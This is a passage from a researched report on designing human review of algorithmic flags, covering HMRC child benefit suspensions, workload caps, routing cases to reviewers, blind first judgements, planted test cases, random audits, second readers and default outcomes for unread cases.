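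When precision fell from two in three to one in three, the number of needless reviews officials carried out for every two useful ones rose from one to four. But precision alone does not show that the algorithm fails. If a third of the housing benefit claims it picks are wrong, it finds errors at more than three times the rate of random selection when one claim in ten is wrong overall, but does no better than random selection when a third of all claims are wrong.

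#### Child benefit and travel records

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used Home Office travel records to look for families who had moved abroad but still claimed child benefit. It suspended 23,794 claims. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% of them were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

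The travel records included flights that people had booked but never taken. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* recounts that one family had stayed behind because a child had a seizure at the departure gate. Some families in Northern Ireland had come home through Dublin airport. Errors like these are systematic, so they repeatedly affect the same kinds of people, and raising a threshold would not remove them.

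The measured error rate also depended heavily on when it was measured. By the end of December 2025, HMRC had found more than 17,000 of the families to be legitimate claimants and only 1,019 to be claiming incorrectly, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, so the flags' precision among the cases decided by then was below 6%. In March 2026, HMRC told MPs that additional quality checks had put the number of incorrect claims at 9,600, or 40%, as Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises.

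Open cases explain part of the change, since difficult cases take longest to resolve. But The Detail later put the number of wrongly suspended families at about 13,700, with about 500 cases unresolved. At least 3,000 families that HMRC had counted as legitimate in December were therefore no longer counted that way. The software's errors are measured here against human follow-up, which also contained many errors.

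A precision of 40% is higher than MASAI's 30.5%, the share of recalled women who had cancer, but the two flags have very different consequences. A recalled woman is examined again and treated only after a biopsy confirms cancer. HMRC stopped the money before asking for evidence. It has since added employment checks at the start and given families longer to send evidence, and it plans to resume the scheme.

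None of these figures covers missed errors, because HMRC investigated only the claims that the travel data had flagged. Spending figures allow a rough estimate of the share that was caught. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that child benefit cost £13.3 billion in 2024-25, paid to about 6.9 million families, and that HMRC estimated overpayments from fraud and error at £270 million. An average family therefore receives about £1,900 a year. If the 9,600 incorrect claims were of average size, they were worth about £18 million a year, or 7% of the estimated overpayments. Much of the rest would involve errors that travel records can't reveal, so the 7% reflects the limited range of errors this kind of flag can detect more than how well it detects them.

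The National Audit Office (NAO) found that HMRC's performance measures focused on compliance outcomes and produced limited data. Gareth Davies, the head of the NAO, said the first rollout had not struck the right balance between detecting fraud and managing the effects on claimants.

### Who publishes what

To judge a review queue, an outsider needs to know how often it leads to mistaken action, how many true cases it misses, how long reviewers spend on each case and how long cases wait. The table shows the available figures for the fields with the best-documented queues.

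| Field | Wrong actions | Missed cases | Time per case | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Yes, routinely | Yes, through interval cancers | In research | Not in the main trials |
| UK benefit checks | After campaigners or auditors stepped in | Only as an estimate of total losses | Not routinely | Counts of unresolved cases |
| UK asylum decisions | Sampled quality scores and appeal results | Small samples of grants | Average decisions per caseworker | Size of the backlog |
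| Social media | Some companies' precision and reversal figures | Mostly the companies' own estimates | Not routinely | Median time for complaints in the EU |
| US health insurance | Reversals on appeal | Not routinely | Through journalists and lawsuits | Disputed between payers and hospitals |
| Transaction monitoring | Rough industry estimates | Not routinely | Not routinely | In enforcement orders |

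Wrong actions are the easiest errors to count because reviewers and appeals uncover them in the ordinary course of work. Finding missed cases takes extra staff time and can be embarrassing, which helps explain why breast screening, with its registries, is almost the only field that measures them.

The lack of data on time per case is harder to excuse, because case-handling software can record it automatically. Hovda and colleagues had times for 441,276 readings from Norway's screening database. The raw times ranged from zero seconds to 4 hours and 47 minutes, presumably because some radiologists had forgotten to log out. Removing the 0.6% of readings that lasted more than ten minutes cut the average from 48 seconds to 41 but left the median at 25. An organisation could easily publish the median and the share of decisions made in under, say, ten seconds. Together with the size of the backlog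 and a random check of closed cases from the same months, those figures would show whether a queue had shrunk because reviewers spent less time on each case.

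## Designing queues that keep review real

Publishing review times would show that a queue is rushed but would not fix it. The ten reviewers in the running example would still receive 85 more flags a day than they can review at 9.6 minutes each. Most remedies that researchers and regulators suggest also take up reviewers' time, and this team has none to spare.

### Capping the workload

The laws on human review set no maximum caseload, but some professions have one. According to *Informatics applied to cytology*, technicians in US laboratories who read cervical smears may screen no more than 100 slides in eight hours and no more than 12.5 an hour, an average of at least 4.8 minutes each. New software can make a cap obsolete. Laboratories generally accept higher counts for slides that a computer has already screened, because the technician examines a smaller area of each one.

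A cap can also cover a whole institution, as *Flow-by-Flow* proposes. If K is the review time that the institution allows in each period, Q(t) is the time that the backlog needs in period t, and A(t) is the time that newly admitted cases need, the next period's backlog is

Q(t+1) = max(0, Q(t) + A(t) − K)

The ten reviewers have 4,800 minutes a day (K) for 5,616 minutes of arriving work (A), so the backlog grows by 816 minutes, or 85 cases, every day. To stop the growth, the organisation has to decide which cases to leave unreviewed, and outsiders can question that decision. Without a cap, the same shortage leads to hasty reviews without anyone deciding on them or counting them.

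If the organisation chose the 85 flags to leave out by lottery, it would lose about 13 of the 90 true cases that the software flags each day. Leaving out the 85 lowest-scored flags would lose only about four, if true cases thin out evenly between the two threshold settings in the earlier example. But then nobody would notice if the software began to give true cases low scores. A team could guard against that by reviewing a small random sample of the low-scored flags.

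The main objection to caps is that they leave cases unreviewed, which can be worse than reviewing them in a hurry. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the true cases they see when they spend 9.6 minutes on each flag. By reviewing the 500 highest-scored flags, they catch about 69 true cases a day. Reviewing all 585 flags at 8.2 minutes each catches more unless the faster pace lowers their recognition rate below about 76%. If the cap drops flags at random instead, the break-even rate is about 68%.

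*Flow-by-Flow* recommends that organisations plot errors, such as wrong approvals and later reversals, against daily workload, and cap the workload below the point where errors start to rise. The paper's proposal rests on theory and simulation, and no institution has tried it.

### Sending each case to the right reviewer

When time is limited, it also matters who reviews which case. In research on "learning to defer", software estimates how likely it and each reviewer are to decide a case correctly, then assigns the case to whichever is most likely to be right. Early methods ignored workload, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that they would send every case to the strongest analyst.

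When each analyst can take only so many cases, the strongest analyst should take the ones that colleagues are most likely to get wrong. Suppose a senior analyst has a 95% chance of deciding case A correctly and a 90% chance on case B, while a junior analyst has 90% and 60%. Each has time for one case. The senior analyst is better at both but should take B, because the pair then gets an average of 1.8 cases right, compared with 1.55 if they swap.

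*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that solves this problem for a whole batch of fraud alerts at once. Most of the team work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The system can be trained with a single past analyst decision per alert, which is often all that an organisation has. The team tested it on synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones, with nine simulated analysts, and report that it cut the average cost of mistakes by 8.4%.

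The gain varied with the stakes. In one set-up, where a missed fraud counted about 18 times as much as wrongly refusing a customer, mistakes added up to the equivalent of 3.4 missed frauds per 100 alerts, compared with 4.0 when alerts went to analysts at random. In another of the six set-ups, the system did not clearly beat random assignment. The earlier *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) provides a larger test set, with 50 simulated analysts and 300 scenarios, but simulated analysts do not tire or change their habits when the queue grows.

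Alves and colleagues also warn that the best analysts would receive the hardest cases, which would lower their measured accuracy. The researchers suggest also giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and comparing analysts on those.

Like the routing rule in Wang and Rachev's model, software can also send people fewer cases as the queue grows. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model an AI system that answers questions and sends some of them to experts. It sends a question to an expert when

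c × (1 − h) > M

The system sends a question to an expert when (1 − h)c > M, where c is the cost of a wrong answer, h is the AI's accuracy at its stated level of confidence, and M is the full cost of a review, including the delay to later cases. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 and a review costs 5 when the queue is empty. Experts then get every question on which the AI's accuracy is below 95%. If a long queue raises M to 20, the cut-off falls to 80%. If the queue is full, the AI's answer stands. Reviewers in Bartolucci and Vivo's model make a similar adjustment in their heads, where managers can't see it, whereas a software rule at least leaves a record.

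The system has to learn h during use, but it gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews it. If it starts trusting its answers too early, it stops sending them for review and gets no feedback to correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it treat answers at each confidence level as unreliable until reviews show otherwise. They tested the method on simulated data and on sets of mathematical and medical questions, and assumed the experts were always right.

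*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes a related model in which one algorithm classifies posts, selects some for human review and schedules the reviews. So far, the case for assigning work under capacity limits rests on theory and simulated reviewers.

### Judging before seeing the software's view

Reviewers who see the software's recommendation before judging a case may anchor on it, meaning their own judgement stays close to it. An organisation can try to prevent this by having them record their judgement before they see the recommendation.

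Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether the point at which radiologists see an AI's marks affects how often they agree with it. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's marks from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI marked a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

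Judging first helped radiologists when the AI was wrong and hurt them when it was right. On the findings that experts were least likely to dispute, radiologists who judged first were correct 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others, and 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96%. Across all findings, accuracy was 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others, a difference too small for the experiment to establish. The AI alone reached 94%. Radiologists who judged first made little use of the AI afterwards, revising only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses.

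Doctors in a later trial were more willing to change their minds. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians written cases and a chatbot built on GPT-4. Those who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the chatbot's view. Those who used the chatbot from the start scored 85%, and the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. However, they did clearly better than the judge-first group on the final diagnosis and next steps.

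In both studies the AI alone did at least as well as the people it was helping, so delaying its output also delayed good advice. Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's output makes more sense where the software is often wrong, as in a queue where 85% of flags are false.

Neither trial found that a blind first judgement doubles the work, which is the usual objection to it. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. The physicians who judged first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others. The 9% difference was not statistically significant until the researchers left out six participants who had not followed the instructions. An additional 9% would raise the ten reviewers' time to about 10.5 minutes per case, and the backlog would grow by about 126 cases a day instead of 85.

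Making a first judgement could add much more work in a queue where reviewers now glance at a recommendation and accept it, because they would have to do all the reading they currently skip. Participants in both trials were studying the cases anyway.

Reviewers working through a queue of flagged cases are also hard to keep blind to the software's recommendation. Even if the software hides it, they know that every case in the queue was flagged. Mixing in some cleared cases would fix this, and reviewing those cases could also serve as a check on what the software clears.

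### Planting cases with known answers

Airport X-ray screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people tend to miss rare targets. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts stored images of weapons into X-rays of real baggage. This makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback, and measures each screener's hit rate. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

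Screeners who learn to spot unrealistic test images could keep a good hit rate without getting better at finding real weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from an airport with an average hit rate of 88%. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic in some way, including 65% of those with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. For example, a weapon might appear to pass through another object or lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

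Making planted cases more convincing takes a lot of work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center plants cases among the evidence it receives from the city's police. Its quality staff invent suspects, obtain police case numbers and buy blood samples with known alcohol levels, then send everything through the police property room. Between 2015 and 2018 they submitted 973 planted cases. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

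The staff also had to keep the fake evidence from contaminating real records. They registered volunteers' fingerprints under false names and planted the prints only in property and other non-violent cases, because the laboratory searches prints from those cases only in the local database. A benefits agency would need similar precautions to avoid paying an invented claimant, and a bank would need them to avoid reporting an invented customer to the police.

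Disguising tests matters because people may work differently when they know they are being tested, as *Blind testing in firearms* warns. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on announced ones. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares even well-disguised tests to calibrating an instrument, because passing does not guarantee accuracy in the field but failing undermines any claim to it.

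Giving each of the ten reviewers two planted cases a day would take 4% of their time. After 20 working days, each would have decided 40, which is enough to identify a reviewer who misses half of the true cases, but not to tell one who catches 80% from one who catches 70%. Some of the planted cases should be harmless ones with a wrong but persuasive recommendation, because otherwise a reviewer could score 100% by accepting every flag.

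### Checking random samples

Planted cases test reviewers only on problems the organisation has thought of. Random samples of real cases can turn up other mistakes, but they have to include both the cases the software cleared and the ones reviewers decided.

Cervical screening provides figures for both the rate and the severity of misses. In *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides*, software reported 29,625 slides, nearly 70% of the total, as negative. Specialists read these slides and found that 1.72%, about 510, were abnormal. They classed all of the abnormal slides as uncertain or low-grade changes, so few of the misses were likely to be urgent.

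A second check can also reveal differences between reviewers that a team average hides. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes a laboratory that added a rapid reading of 51,792 cases. The laboratory caught 85% to 88% of abnormal cases overall, but individual technologists ranged from 64% to 100%. Some of that spread may be chance, because the smallest caseload was 281, which would include only about nine abnormal cases at the average rate of about 3%.

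Reviewing random samples of cleared cases also improves the software. Lykouris and Weng point out that people review only the posts the algorithm sends them, so the data it learns from leave out all the others.

If the ten reviewers spent 25 of their 500 daily reviews on random checks, the backlog would grow by 110 cases a day instead of 85. A manager under pressure will be tempted to stop the checks first, as the UK Home Office did during its asylum clearance. The organisation could prevent this by setting aside time for checks before it calculates how many cases the team can take.

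### Adding a second reader

A second reader catches the first reader's mistakes only if the two make different ones. Suppose each misses 20% of true cases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 4% of them. If one true case in ten is so hard that neither ever recognises it, and their mistakes on the rest are independent, both miss about 11%. If they make the same mistakes, both miss 20%, the same as one reader.

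This matters because second readings take a lot of reviewer time. If the ten reviewers could get through all 585 daily flags, they would dismiss about 464, including 18 true cases. Rereading every dismissed flag would take 74 hours a day and require more than nine additional reviewers. It would recover about 14 of the 18 true cases if the readers' mistakes were independent, and about eight if one true case in ten was too hard for any reader to catch.

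An AI second reader takes much less staff time than a human one, but even if it is a different model from the one that flagged the cases, it may have learned the same blind spots from similar data.

Readers also lose their independence when they see each other's work. In an ordinary firearms check at the Houston laboratory, the second examiner can read the first one's notes and conclusions. The laboratory also runs blind checks, which hide those notes until both examiners have finished. AI can be swayed in the same way. Everett and colleagues instructed their chatbot to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway.

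People may be more sceptical of an AI first reader than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers on mammograms from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a human, but this did not make up for the AI's additional false alarms. At the cancer rate of ordinary screening, the researchers estimated that 20.8% of women would be recalled with the AI as first reader and 16.8% with a human.

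### When time runs out with no review

Some cases may still reach their deadline unread, so the organisation needs a default outcome. It can approve these cases, treating the flag as false, or deny them, acting on the flag. It can also hold them until a reviewer is free, or pause intake. The table applies each default to the 85 flags a day that the ten reviewers cannot reach.

| Default | Unread flags are a random selection | Unread flags are the lowest-scored | Who bears the errors |
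|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 13 true cases go through | 4 true cases go through | Victims of the fraud or harm, or whoever pays the claim |
| Deny | 72 harmless people face action | 81 harmless people face action | The people wrongly flagged |
| Hold | 85 more cases wait each day, 72 of them harmless | 85 more cases wait each day, 81 of them harmless | Everyone in the queue, and victims if harm continues |
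| Pause intake | About 1,450 cases a day stay outside, 1,440 of them harmless | The same | People who have not yet been able to apply |

If the unread flags are a random selection, denying them does less harm than approving them only if a missed true case is more than 5.5 times as bad as a wrongful denial. If they are the lowest-scored flags, the threshold rises to about 20 times. Reviewing the highest scores first therefore makes it safer to approve the rest, unless a single miss could be catastrophic.

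Software can often do better than denying everything. In a fraud simulation by Alves and colleagues, when a missed fraud counted as much as 18 wrongful refusals, rejecting every alert produced errors equivalent to 4.8 missed frauds per 100 alerts. Letting a model trained on past alerts decide reduced that to 4.6. When a missed fraud counted as much as only 3.5 wrongful refusals, the figures were 24.0 for rejecting everything and 14.1 for the model. Simulated analysts also did better than blanket rejection, but the researchers had designed them to.

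While a flagged account waits for review, the organisation temporarily approves it by leaving it open or denies it by freezing it. As with the suspended drivers, freezing every flagged account would lock out about 2,160 harmless people after 30 working days, but keeping the accounts open would leave about 390 true cases free to continue.

The default for unread flags also affects whether an organisation has a reason to hire more reviewers. Suppose each flag is a $350 insurance claim. If the insurer has to pay unread claims, it loses about $4,600 a day on the 13 it should have refused, which might well cover the cost of two more reviewers. If it can refuse unread claims, it keeps about $25,000 a day that it owes to the other 72 people, minus whatever they win back on appeal. A regulator that wants claims reviewed would therefore make payment the default.

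People who know that cases are approved by default can exploit this by flooding the queue. AI makes this easier wherever anyone can submit a case. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

Pausing intake avoids wrong decisions on flagged cases but affects far more people. To cut flags from 585 to 500, the organisation would have to turn away about 1,450 of its 10,000 daily cases, most of which the software would have cleared immediately. The people turned away would not appear in the backlog figures.

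If submissions keep growing, an institution that caps how many it admits has to turn away a larger share each year. One that starts at full capacity and faces 30% annual growth can admit 77% of submissions after one year and 27% after five. Doubling its staff would delay overload by only 2.6 years. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore proposes limiting how much each verified person can submit and using a score that makes long and complex submissions wait. In its simulations, this combination delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone, but the advantage disappeared if people learned to get around the score within about six years.

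Limits like these are hard to impose where people have a right to be heard. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule restricting the number of claims in an application, but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge. *Flow-by-Flow* accepts that a cap on filings would be much harder to justify in courts than at journals, and that urgent cases would need an exemption or a priority lane. It also recommends quotas or lotteries when controlling demand would require excessive waits.
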